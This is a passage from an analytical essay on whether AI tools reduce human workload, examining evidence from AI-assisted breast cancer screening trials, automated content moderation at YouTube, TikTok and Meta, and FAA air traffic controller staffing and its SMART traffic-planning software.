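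A much larger British trial, EDITH, began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every scan, and Britain screens about 2.1 million women each year, 张 (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

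MASAI saved 0.92 readings per woman. By a rough calculation, the same reduction in Britain would save about 1.9 million readings a year. In PRAIM, radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds to read any other scan. At those speeds, Britain would save between 21,000 and 36,000 hours a year, the working time of 13 to 22 full-time radiologists. MASAI's slightly higher recall rate would mean about 2,300 more recalls a year. If each took an hour, they would use up a small part of the time saved.

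That saving is worthwhile for a whole country, but it will not end the shortage of radiologists. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed EDITH but warned that more radiologists are still needed immediately to cut patients' delays. Many of the patients who face delays already have symptoms and are waiting for scans and biopsies. AI will shorten their waits only if hospitals move the freed hours to that work.

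### Letting AI clear scans alone

Programmes could save readers more work by letting AI clear low-risk scans without a person looking at them. Yao and Chae describe a retrospective Norwegian study in which this would have cut human reading by about 70 per cent and missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found.

AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study published in 2026 that tried the approach prospectively on 31,301 women. The AI cleared low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Workload fell by 63.6 per cent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent, too large an increase to meet the study's standard for "no worse", although the article states that it did. There were about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with roughly one in MASAI's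 first analysis. The extra recalls came from ordinary mammograms, while both detection and recalls stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

PRAIM's data support automatic clearing more strongly. Radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal. Reading each scan twice, at 39 seconds a reading, took about 170 hours of radiologist time per cancer found. Radiologists also recalled 1,885 women whose scans were tagged normal and who did not have cancer. In a simulation where nobody read these scans, detection was still 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls were 15 per cent lower.

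But much of that gain in detection came from the safety net, which a programme can use without automatic clearing. Automatic clearing should therefore be judged by comparing those 20 cancers with what the radiologists would do with about 3,400 hours. A hospital where women with lumps wait weeks for a biopsy might well find a larger number of dangerous cancers by spending those hours on biopsies. The harder objection is that automatic clearing could delay the discovery of unexpected errors. If the AI misreads images from a new X-ray machine, a radiologist reading the scans may notice within days, whereas with automatic clearing the first sign could be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

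AI can also work as an independent reader whose opinion the humans do not see. In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study that Eisemann and colleagues summarise, one radiologist plus AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women. Britain's GEMINI study kept both human readers and added AI as a third. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* explains that when the AI would have recalled a woman but the humans would not, two or three senior readers looked at her scan again. This can find cancers that both human readers missed, but it takes more of the senior readers' time.

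### How readers behave when most scans look safe

At PRAIM's rate, a radiologist who reads 200 tagged scans a week would find a cancer among them about once every nine months, so it would be natural to start skimming. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on a scan with neither a tag nor an alert. The researchers could not time readings in the comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the difference came from the tag rather than from these scans being easier. Some extra speed is desirable, since it saves time on scans that carry little risk.

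PRAIM's counts contain a possible warning sign. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in tagged scans, but would have found about 36 at the comparison group's rate. Complacency is one explanation, though complacent radiologists would probably have sent fewer of these scans to a consensus conference and recalled fewer of the women. The AI group sent the same share as the comparison group (about 5 per cent) and recalled slightly more. The two groups had only 45 of these cancers between them, and the radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, so the gap may reflect chance or differences between the women.

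PRAIM also had a protection that MASAI lacked for low-risk scans. For 59 per cent of the women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI software, so the other read the scan without seeing the tag. In MASAI, a single radiologist who could see the score read each low-risk scan, so there was no second reader to catch a cancer missed through carelessness. MASAI's interval cancer rate suggests that this did no serious harm over the 20 months of the trial.

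Laboratory studies are unlikely to settle the matter. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 85 of the 220 patients had cancer. This high proportion makes it practical to study how readers respond to AI, but not how well they stay attentive when cancers are thousands of scans apart. Readers may also lose skill. In a colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection fell after they had worked with AI.

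### Why relief is easier to show here

| Setting | Separate, fixed cases? | Does the truth emerge later? | Spare human judgement? | Person still sees every case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Yes | Mostly, through biopsies and interval cancers | Yes | Yes, unless AI clears scans |
| Emergency dispatch | Usually one call | For some, such as cardiac arrests | No | Not with diversion |
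| Hospital wards | No, patients change by the hour | Partly | No | Yes |
| Control towers | No, traffic is continuous | Rarely, since collisions are so rare | Sometimes an assistant | Yes |
| Content moderation | Usually one post | Often disputed | Seldom | No |

A mammogram does not change, so software can assign it to either route at random and experts can review it again years later. A biopsy can also establish whether a suspicious area was cancer, even if the patient is then treated. On a ward, by contrast, if a nurse acts on a warning from a system like CONCERN and the patient recovers, nobody can tell whether the patient would have got worse without the warning. Moderators also lack a comparable test for whether a post was ironic.

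Having a second reading to spare makes the greatest difference to safety, because a screening programme that drops it still has a trained person looking at the scan. A dispatch centre that diverts a call usually removes the only person who would have heard it, so cutting the calls its staff answer by 44 per cent would be much riskier than cutting readings by 44 per cent.

Other services can create some of these conditions for a trial. Copenhagen's researchers did this by checking emergency calls against the cardiac arrest registry. A platform could have two moderators independently judge a random sample of posts its AI has already moderated, which would at least show how often people agree with the AI and with each other.

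### From a trial to routine use

Trials tend to attract keen staff and close supervision, so the gains may shrink once the researchers leave. This concern applies less to PRAIM, which ran in working clinics and did not select radiologists by experience. But the vendor trained the radiologists and monitored the AI's predictions throughout. Eisemann and colleagues note that their data come from a learning phase and that readers may behave differently as they get used to the system.

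The software's performance can also change in a new place. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect patients' care, its scores were distributed differently on new scans than on the older scans they had tested, so they had to reset the threshold for calling a scan suspicious. If the system had been sorting scans in actual care, the wrong threshold could have sent too many or too few of them to two readers.

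A single clinic will struggle to tell from its own interval cancers whether replacing a reader with AI is causing harm. If it screens 20,000 women a year, it can expect about 35 interval cancers among them at MASAI's double-reading rate. A 20 per cent rise would make 42, which is well within normal year-to-year variation, and the count would not be complete for two years. Programmes therefore need to pool their data on interval cancers nationally. In the meantime, each clinic can check every week what share of scans the AI rates as high risk. A sudden change after a software update or a new X-ray machine is a reason to bring back the second reader until someone has found the cause.

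## Content moderation: AI decides and people handle the exceptions

In breast screening, at least one radiologist usually still reads every scan. On a large social media platform, people see only a small fraction of the posts, and software decides the rest. Ali Law, a policy director at TikTok, told British MPs that users upload about 100 million videos to the platform a day (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026). Watching each for 30 seconds would take more than 100,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so platforms will always need software to screen uploads. They are now changing how they handle the small share of decisions that people used to make.

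### From upload to appeal

TikTok's automated systems scan each video at upload. If a video later passes certain view counts, they check it again and may refer it to a person, so reviewers spend their time where a mistake would reach the most viewers. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes a similar division of labour at YouTube, where software finds videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. Users can also report videos. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, YouTube emails the creator after most removals and offers an appeal.

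Moderation software typically scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule. The platform sets two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper one, sends those between the two to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest up.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day, of which 1,000 break its rules, and the software scores them like this:

| Score | Posts | Posts that break the rules |
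|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 500 | 475 |
| 80–94 | 400 | 300 |
| 50–79 | 600 | 150 |
| 0–49 | 98,500 | 75 |

A human review takes one minute, and for simplicity we assume the reviewers never make mistakes. Users appeal against 40 per cent of wrongful removals and 8 per cent of correct ones. Each appeal takes three minutes, because someone has to read the complaint and look at the post again.

| Software removes | People review | Wrongful removals | Harmful posts left up | Appeals | Human time |
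|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 and over | 50–94 | 25 | 75 | 84 | 20.9 hours |
| 80 and over | 50–79 | 125 | 75 | 124 | 16.2 hours |
| 50 and over | None | 575 | 75 | 304 | 15.2 hours |
| 95 and over | None | 25 | 525 | 48 | 2.4 hours |

Lowering the upper threshold from 95 to 80 saves almost five hours a day but causes 100 more wrongful removals. Lowering it again to 50 eliminates first reviews but saves only one more hour, because appeals take up nearly all the time that reviewers would have spent on the posts. A manager who counted only first reviews would miss this work. Wrongful removals also more than quadruple, and 345 of the wrongly removed posts stay down because nobody appeals.

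The cheapest setting, in the last row, leaves more than half the harmful posts up. A more accurate model would improve every row, since fewer posts would fall in the middle bands, but the platform would still have to choose where to put the thresholds. It can set them differently for each rule. Wrongly removing a holiday video for a few hours does far less damage than leaving up a film of a child being abused, but wrongly removing political satire may do more damage than leaving up a post that breaks the rules.

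### When the moderators went home in 2020

In spring 2020 the pandemic forced platforms to make this choice quickly, because many moderators could not work from the office. YouTube considered limiting enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. Instead, it let software remove more videos without human review, and knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

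| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |

The removal totals come from Tubefilter (2020), and the extremism and appeals figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube said removals had more than doubled, but the increase in these totals is 87 per cent.

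Half of all appeals succeeded, but the error rate across all removals was probably lower, because creators who appealed probably had better cases than those who did not. They appealed against only 2.9 per cent of removals, up slightly from 2.7 per cent in the previous quarter. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, or 1.4 per cent of everything it removed. If half of all removals had been wrong, the total would have been about 5.7 million. The real number probably lies between these two figures, a range too wide to be much use. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for most videos removed without human review, which was fairer to creators but gave them less reason to appeal.

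Facebook made the opposite error that quarter. It said in August 2020 that, with fewer reviewers, it had acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury on Facebook and Instagram, and on less child sexual exploitation on Instagram. It did remove 22.5 million posts for hate speech, far more than in the previous quarter. Appeals fell because the company could not always offer them, so the drop is not evidence that it made fewer mistakes.

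By September, YouTube was bringing human reviewers back. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube removed twice as many videos after switch to AI moderation* reported that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, had told the Financial Times that machines could spot potentially harmful videos but were worse at deciding which to remove. YouTube still depended on the software for detection. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that the software had found 95 per cent of the videos removed that quarter.

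The episode is useful evidence because the pandemic, rather than YouTube's confidence in its software, determined when the change happened. However, YouTube changed its thresholds at the same time as it lost reviewers, and lockdown may have changed what people uploaded. The 2020 figures are also not a reliable estimate of current error rates, because the software is six years old and today's language models understand context far better.

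Meta, Facebook's owner, later raised its own thresholds. In January 2025 it said that automated scanning had "resulted in too many mistakes" and that it would focus on severe violations such as drugs and fraud, according to *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, a Bloomberg article carried by The Star in September 2025.

### TikTok cuts its moderation teams

In October 2024 TikTok said that automated technology removed 80 per cent of the content that broke its rules (quoted in TBIJ, *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was over 97 per cent of 188 million removed videos (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026), though the company may have calculated the two figures differently. Even 3 per cent of 188 million is about 62,000 videos a day, excluding the videos that people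 reviewed and kept.

TikTok put more than 400 London jobs at risk in 2025 and completed the cuts by the end of that year. In August 2026 it announced that it would close its Nashville office and cut 250 jobs, some of them in moderation (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). In Dublin, most of the posts it planned to cut that summer were in trust and safety, according to Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that records large job losses. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that the company was also creating 320 new posts there, so the net loss was about 300. The Next Web's *TikTok weighs about 300 more job cuts at its Dublin hub* (2026) puts that at about a tenth of the local workforce, after a similar number of cuts a year earlier.

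These numbers are a poor guide to how much human work AI has replaced. Law told MPs that some of the staff who left had labelled examples for training AI, and others had taught moderators how to interpret the rules. Agency workers in other countries were due to replace some of the London moderators, according to a Sky News report carried by Channel 103, a Jersey radio station. Moving a moderator's work to a contractor abroad shrinks the London payroll but doesn't reduce the human time the work takes.

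In 2025, MPs asked TikTok for evidence that the cuts would not harm users. The company replied that its analysis showed a "positive impact on user safety", but the committee complained that it had supplied neither the data nor a risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025). In March 2026, Law said that TikTok tested such changes for speed and effectiveness before making them, and had shared some of the results with Ofcom, the British regulator. These tests may be good evidence, but outsiders cannot check them.

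TikTok's public figures mostly concern speed. In the third quarter of 2025, it found 99.3 per cent of the videos it removed before any user reported them, and removed 90 per cent before anyone had watched them. Both percentages are shares of the videos TikTok removed, so they leave out harmful videos that nobody caught. They also include videos TikTok wrongly removed, so a system that took down millions of harmless videos at upload would score very well.

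Law also said that 98 per cent of the removed videos had fewer than 1,000 views. If that rate still held in the second quarter of 2026, about 3.8 million videos reached at least 1,000 views before TikTok took them down. This number is worth tracking because it comes closer to measuring what happened to users.

On the day of the hearing, a police report described sex offenders using TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for performing on live streams. The MP Daniel Zeichner said a human would have spotted this instantly. He may be right, but only if someone had been watching the right stream, and nobody has shown that the London moderators would have been. The case shows that the current system misses serious abuse, but we can't tell whether the cuts made things worse without knowing how often the old system missed it.

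### Meta's plan and its stated gains

Meta published its plan in March 2026, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Its new systems cover the languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys it only when it consistently does better than current methods. People will still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account. On the same day, Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would soon cut back its use of outside moderation contractors.

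Meta aims to have AI handle about 90 per cent of reviews by the end of 2026, but only for certain types of content, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The company could therefore meet the target on spam while people still decided most bullying cases. Language models had already taken over half of review requests by June. Because that figure is based on the number of requests rather than the time they take, it may overstate the time saved, as with diverted emergency calls.

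Meta's early tests point to large gains in some areas. AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no existing review team had caught. This protects users but doesn't reduce moderators' workload, because nobody was doing that work before. User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80 per cent, which comes closest of these results to measuring an outcome.

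Meta's claim of 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans is harder to interpret without the underlying error rates. It also refers to mistakes per decision, not the total number. AI review is cheap, so Meta may well review more posts than it could with people. If it made 15 per cent more decisions, the total number of mistakes would be about the same as before.

Sources inside Meta told the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that staff lacked good measures of performance. Meta rejects these claims. One employee quoted by Harrison Dupré had repeatedly tried to contact particular teams about a problem and found that the teams no longer existed. This is more worrying than a smaller headcount, because people can't handle the exceptions if there is nobody to receive them.

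Public data cannot yet settle the dispute, because the enforcement figures in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) stop at the end of 2025, before most of the change took place. Meta has also moved to half-yearly reporting, so outsiders will wait longer to see any rise in errors.

EU law requires large platforms to publish how many moderators they employ. X's report shows 1,486 in the EU, half as many as in 2023, according to The Star. These figures do not show whether the cuts have left users worse off.

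### What moderators say, and what companies say

Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators in 2025, and all but one said their AI tools made the job harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said the suggestions were wrong about 80 per cent of the time, so her team ignored them. Kevin (a pseudonym), a Nigerian who moderates TikTok videos, described a clip of a car travelling at 200 kilometres an hour. The AI pointed to the low fuel gauge and missed the speedometer. He has to correct such errors, which takes time away from more urgent videos and, he suspects, trains the AI to replace him.

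Michael Nkoko, a former moderator for a Meta contractor, had to handle appeals from people whose posts the AI had removed for no good reason. His daily quota stayed the same, so the appeals "created more work". This is the same kind of rework as in the threshold example.

The percentages are the impressions of thirteen workers whose jobs are under threat, and they are not a representative sample. The models have also improved a great deal since then. The workers' more lasting argument is that the task keeps changing. Users invent slurs, and people who groom children learn which words the filters catch. They use phrases like "Let's party" to suggest moving to a less strict app, or put Xs between the letters of a blocked word. Somebody has to notice a new code before anyone can train the software to catch it. Meta says its new systems can recognise coded language that changes quickly. If so,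 it could show this by publishing how long the systems take to catch a new term compared with human teams.

The AI also depends on moderators for its training. Meta trained its language models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made on appeals, and YouTube said in 2020 that human review was necessary to train its systems. A company that dismisses most of its reviewers will have fewer fresh decisions to train on when rules or slang change, and fewer people to check whether the AI is still right.

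The companies argue that AI moderation is faster, can handle more content, and spares people from terrible material. Speed matters most for content such as footage of a mass shooting, where every view does harm and human reviewers working through a queue could not act before the first one. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, says that moderating all its text and audio by hand would take hundreds of thousands of people working around the clock.

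The harm to moderators is serious. RMIT reports that 140 former moderators at one company were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Law said that the amount of graphic material reaching TikTok's human moderators had fallen by 76 per cent. This may be the clearest benefit of the change, but its effect on each moderator depends on how many remain. Each would see about half as much as before if TikTok halved the team, and just as much if it cut the team by 76 per cent. The figure would be more useful if TikTok gave it per moderator, alongside rates of sick leave and trauma.

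### Child-abuse reports and the people who sort them

When a post shows a crime, there is more to do than remove it. US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse that they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to police. When an MP said Facebook accounted for the vast majority of such reports in Britain, Meta's Rebecca Stimson replied that this was partly because the company was effective at finding the material. Roblox said an AI system for detecting early signs of child endangerment had helped it identify 1,200 reports of potential exploitation for NCMEC. Neither statement includes the number of reports that gave police enough information to act.

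More reports can mean that police help fewer children, even if the AI finds more real cases. Suppose investigators receive 1,000 reports a week, 400 of which are usable. A platform then switches to a more sensitive system that sends 3,000, of which 600 are usable. If investigators can still sort only 1,000 a week and cannot tell in advance which are good, they will find about 200 usable reports, half as many as before, and the backlog will grow by 2,000 a week. The platform's figures would still show a threefold rise in reports. Chicago's gunshot alerts similarly looked productive while they tied up the officers who had to respond.

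Cutting out human review can also create legal work. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court covering the western United States ruled that an investigator should have obtained a warrant before opening images that Google had reported. Google's software had matched the images to known abuse material, but no employee had opened them. Skipping human review spares moderators from seeing such images, but investigators may then need a warrant to view them.

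Police can't tell from the total number of reports whether a backlog of this kind is growing. They would need to record how long each report waits before somebody examines it and whether it contains enough to identify a suspect or a child. They should also keep separate figures for reports that a person checked before sending and those that came straight from software. If the unchecked reports are much worse, a few more moderators at the platform could save police more hours than the moderators spend. But the platform would pay for the moderators and the police would get the benefit, so the platform has little reason to hire them unless a regulator requires it.

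### A shortage the employers chose

The companies created much of the shortage of moderators by cutting their jobs. An open letter published by the TUC, the British trade union federation, says that TikTok's revenue in the UK and Europe had grown by 40 per cent when it decided on the London redundancies. According to heise, informants say that Meta is automating moderation mainly to help pay for its enormous investments in AI, but Meta denies that this is the reason.

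This makes the layoffs almost worthless as evidence that AI relieves reviewers, because the wage bill would fall whether or not the AI worked. Some of the work may also shift to contractors, investigators and users who spend weeks trying to recover an account. AI is easily better than no review, which is the fair comparison for the first scan of 100 million videos. But people used to decide the disputed and subtle cases, so there AI should be compared with the moderators who lost their jobs. The companies have published too little to show which does better.

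Roblox's experience might be more informative. Its former finance chief told investors in 2024 that AI had reduced the need for manual moderation while headcount stayed flat, and by the second quarter of 2025 the platform had 41 per cent more users than a year earlier. This would be strong evidence of relief if the same number of moderators could protect that many more children equally well. But Roblox did not answer when Bloomberg asked how many moderators it now had, and several US lawsuits accuse it of failing to protect children from predators, which it denies.

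## Air traffic control: planning for fewer controllers with better tools

While Meta and TikTok cut moderators' jobs, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, is hiring controllers as fast as it can train them. It has also lowered its estimate of how many it needs. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, released in May, the FAA set full staffing at 12,563 certified controllers. Two years earlier the figure was 14,633, according to AvBrief's *FAA Says It Can Cut 2,000 Controller Positions From ‘Full Staffing’ Level*. About 11,000 were working, so the new target reduced the official shortage from about 3,600 controllers to 1,600. It did not change anyone's workload.

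### How a short-staffed facility copes

Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Controllers in an airport tower decide when each aircraft may take off, land or cross a runway. Approach controllers line up arrivals in the surrounding airspace, and controllers in regional centres handle aircraft on the way between airports. Traffic managers plan how many flights to send through each area, and controllers keep those flights apart.

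New controllers start at the FAA's academy and then learn on live traffic at a single facility, a process that takes two to three years. Controllers who move to another facility have to train again. Of the 4,000 people in training in April 2026, about 1,000 had already been certified elsewhere. The FAA expects 951 trainees to drop out or fail in the 2026 financial year, or 43 per cent of that year's planned intake. Short-staffed facilities also have trainees work the positions they have already mastered, which delays the rest of their training.

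When too few controllers are available, the FAA can reduce traffic, which delays passengers but protects controllers from overload. It can also order overtime, which cost $259 million in 2025, up from $110 million in 2021. The FAA itself calls the recent overtime levels far beyond reasonable. Shortages were still disrupting several major airports in June, when the agency extended its relief measures for the Northeast, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief*. A supervisor can also combine two positions under one controller, as happened in the Washington tower. This keeps flights moving but puts the strain on one person.

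### Where the 2,000 posts went

The FAA says it based the new target on a review by the Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies. The board found the agency's older staffing models sound but recommended improvements. The most important change was to the availability factor, which is roughly the number of controllers the FAA must employ for each one it needs on duty, given leave, training and other time away from traffic. The FAA cut the factor from 2.14 to 1.87.

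If the target is proportional to this factor, the change alone would reduce it from 14,633 to about 12,790, which is nearly 90 per cent of the cut. The FAA calls the new factor a more accurate assessment of how much time controllers have for operational duties. If that is right, the old target was too high, and better tools had little to do with the reduction. But if the new factor assumes that scheduling will improve, the FAA has lowered the target before the improvement has happened. Attendance records could show which is true, although local managers still keep them by hand.

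Hiring will not fill even the smaller number of posts soon. The plan forecasts 11,312 certified controllers in September 2028, still 1,251 short, although the FAA (2026) said when announcing the plan that it would "erase the longstanding staffing shortage". The agency will also start reporting a measure that counts each trainee as a fraction of a certified controller. This will make the reported gap smaller without adding anyone, though it is easier to defend than counting remote nurses in a ward's staffing ratio, because trainees do handle real traffic.

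Staffing also varies widely between locations, which the national figures don't show. In September 2025, Nashville had 27 certified controllers against a target of 52, while Kalamazoo in Michigan had 46 against a target of 39. Because controllers must retrain when they move, transfers from Kalamazoo can't quickly fill Nashville's shortage.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, helped the FAA build a staffing model in 2015, but it told AvBrief that it had no part in the 2026 plan and was reviewing it. Controllers know which duties keep them away from traffic, and the new factor depends on estimating that time correctly. Being left out doesn't make the union's old target right, though, and a union has an interest in a high one.

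### Finding another hour in the shift

The FAA hopes to make up the remaining shortage by getting more work from each shift. In 2025, controllers spent an average of 4.0 hours of an eight-hour shift working traffic, down from 4.7 in 2008. They spent another 1.2 hours on other duties, and the FAA counts one hour for meals and breaks and 2.3 hours as available time. These figures add up to 8.5 hours, half an hour longer than the shift, so the available time may be overstated.

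The FAA argues that scheduling software could raise time on position to five hours a shift and so meet the staffing target. By simple arithmetic, about 4.6 hours would be enough, because 11,000 controllers working traffic for that long would supply as many hours as 12,563 controllers do at the current rate. That is just over half an hour more than the current time on position and slightly below the 2008 level.

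The timing of that half-hour matters, however. If controllers are mostly free between rushes, working them harder at 2 p.m. won't shorten the queue of arrivals at 5 p.m. Software could help by moving shift start times, as far as fatigue allows. That would not be enough at Nashville, where 27 controllers would have to spend 7.7 hours of every shift on position to do the work of 52.

The FAA also blames manual scheduling for the growth in overtime, but its own data suggest other causes. Managers scheduled by hand throughout the period from 2013 to 2025, yet the overtime rate rose from 1.7 to 7.3 per cent, while average time on position fell by only about seven minutes a shift. Over the past decade, traffic grew slightly and the number of certified controllers fell slightly, which probably explains part of the increase in overtime.

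Most of the tools meant to close the gap are planned or only partly in place:

| Measure | Status | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower availability factor | Adopted in May 2026 | A lower target, with no time saved |
| Scheduling software | Planned; the FAA had none in May | More time on position |
| Time tracking | Agreed in October | A record of how controllers spend their shifts |
| Digital flight strips | Replacing paper in towers | Less manual work |
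| Tower simulators | Planned for 117 facilities | Training up to 27% shorter |
| AI traffic planning | In use around Washington since September; expanding | Fewer traffic peaks |

The time tracking comes from a pay agreement with NATCA, described in Ryan's *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (2026). Local managers and union representatives will also write scheduling guidelines based on expected traffic, and the most understaffed facilities will get priority for transfers. These changes need no AI, and they may help places like Nashville more than any of the software. The time records will also be a baseline for judging later tools, if the FAA collects them for long enough before the scheduling software arrives.

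### AI that plans traffic

The FAA's main AI project is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). In May, Thales, Palantir and Air Space Intelligence were working on it. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes one participant as saying that the project was not focused on "safety critical functions". Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in Air Traffic AI Contractor* that in June the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth up to $875.9 million for SMART and a second system.

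SMART uses airline schedules, weather forecasts, airport capacity and other data to predict where traffic will build up, and recommends changes to traffic managers. In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described software that could find conflicts up to 45 days ahead and suggest moving flights by a few minutes, Quartz reports. These are scheduling conflicts, in which too many flights are due in the same place at once, whereas the alert in the Washington tower warned that two aircraft were about to collide.

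SMART therefore cannot take over the work of keeping aircraft apart, but it could make that work easier by spreading traffic more evenly. Fifteen aircraft arriving evenly over an hour are easier to handle than 15 arriving in 20 minutes. The relief would last only if the FAA left some of the freed capacity unused, but the agency also wants SMART to increase how much traffic the system can carry. If airlines fill each gap with another flight, passengers will benefit but controllers may be as busy as before.

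The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September. The trial rerouted 180 flights, saving about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). The minutes saved are flying time, not controllers' time. The trial may have added to the staff's work, because specialists have to validate each recommendation and someone has to pass on the new route. To show that SMART relieves controllers, the FAA would need to compare overtime, combined positions and the number of aircraft per controller at similar times with and without it.

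The same article, published on 13 November, reported that the FAA was extending SMART to all 22 regional centres, although the 90-day evaluation was not due to end until 20 December. Citing an internal document that Politico had reviewed, Ryan reports that the agency is also negotiating for the right to buy shares in Air Space Intelligence. If it gets the shares, it will have a financial interest in the success of a product it is responsible for evaluating.

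At its maximum value, the contract would cost about $73 million a year, or 28 per cent of what the FAA spent on controllers' overtime in 2025. SMART could therefore pay for itself by reducing overtime alone, although the FAA is buying it mainly to reduce delays. In April, Duffy asked Congress for $6 billion to $10 billion for AI in air traffic control, on top of $12.5 billion already approved for new equipment.

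NATCA says the FAA did not consult it on SMART's design, testing or introduction. The union's president, Nick Daniels, had earlier said that the technology upgrades were "not competition for the controller workforce", so the union is not objecting to new tools in general. NATCA may not speak for every controller, however. Giaritelli (2026) reported in *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* that more than 400 people identifying as controllers had warned of a system at breaking point.

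On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to pause use of SMART in the Washington area. They wrote that they had seen no safety testing reports, and that several sources had told them front-line staff heard about the launch only days ahead or not at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers remained in charge (Shepardson, 2026).

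Duffy's answer addresses the fear that software will direct aircraft, but a planning tool can still affect safety by sending too much traffic to a sector. The letter asks whether the FAA treats SMART as "high-impact" AI, a category that under federal policy includes AI used in traffic control systems. That label would require testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and enough training for operators. It also asks whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records the overrides. A log of overrides would be especially useful because it would show which recommendations experienced staff considered unworkable.

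### Three accidents and what they say about staffing

The NTSB found that the workload of the combined controller positions was only one of several causes of the January 2025 collision near Washington, so a shortage of controllers does not fully explain it. Press summaries often leave out the other causes. Quartz, for instance, mentions only the effect of excessive workload on controllers' performance.

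The supervisor that night had spare controllers but did not use them. The FAA counts the time of a controller who is free to open a second position as available time, and it wants to convert more of that time into work on position. Software that fills every spare hour could leave nobody to open a second position when traffic suddenly builds up. A scheduling system should keep some free time in reserve and alert the supervisor when one controller's traffic passes a set limit.

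There is much less evidence about the role of staffing in the accident at New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026, when an Air Canada regional jet struck a fire truck on a runway and both pilots died. Quartz and the lawmakers' letter both mention the crash in making the case for modernisation, but neither cites a finding by investigators that short staffing caused it. The FAA's plan shows that six months earlier the tower had 32 certified controllers against a target of 37, and seven more who were retraining after a transfer. These numbers do not show how many people were on duty when the jet landed or whether anyone was working combined positions, so they are not enough to make the crash evidence for or against the staffing plan.

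Staffing and technology both failed in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working two positions late at night while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar display, and the main telephone system was out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw that two aircraft were converging but couldn't reach him by phone.

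The controller was busy with a late arrival at another airport and noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision. He told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Their onboard collision-avoidance system then instructed them to climb, but they followed the controller. A cargo jet was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, concluded in its 2004 report that managers had for years tolerated a practice that left one controller to work alone on quiet nights.

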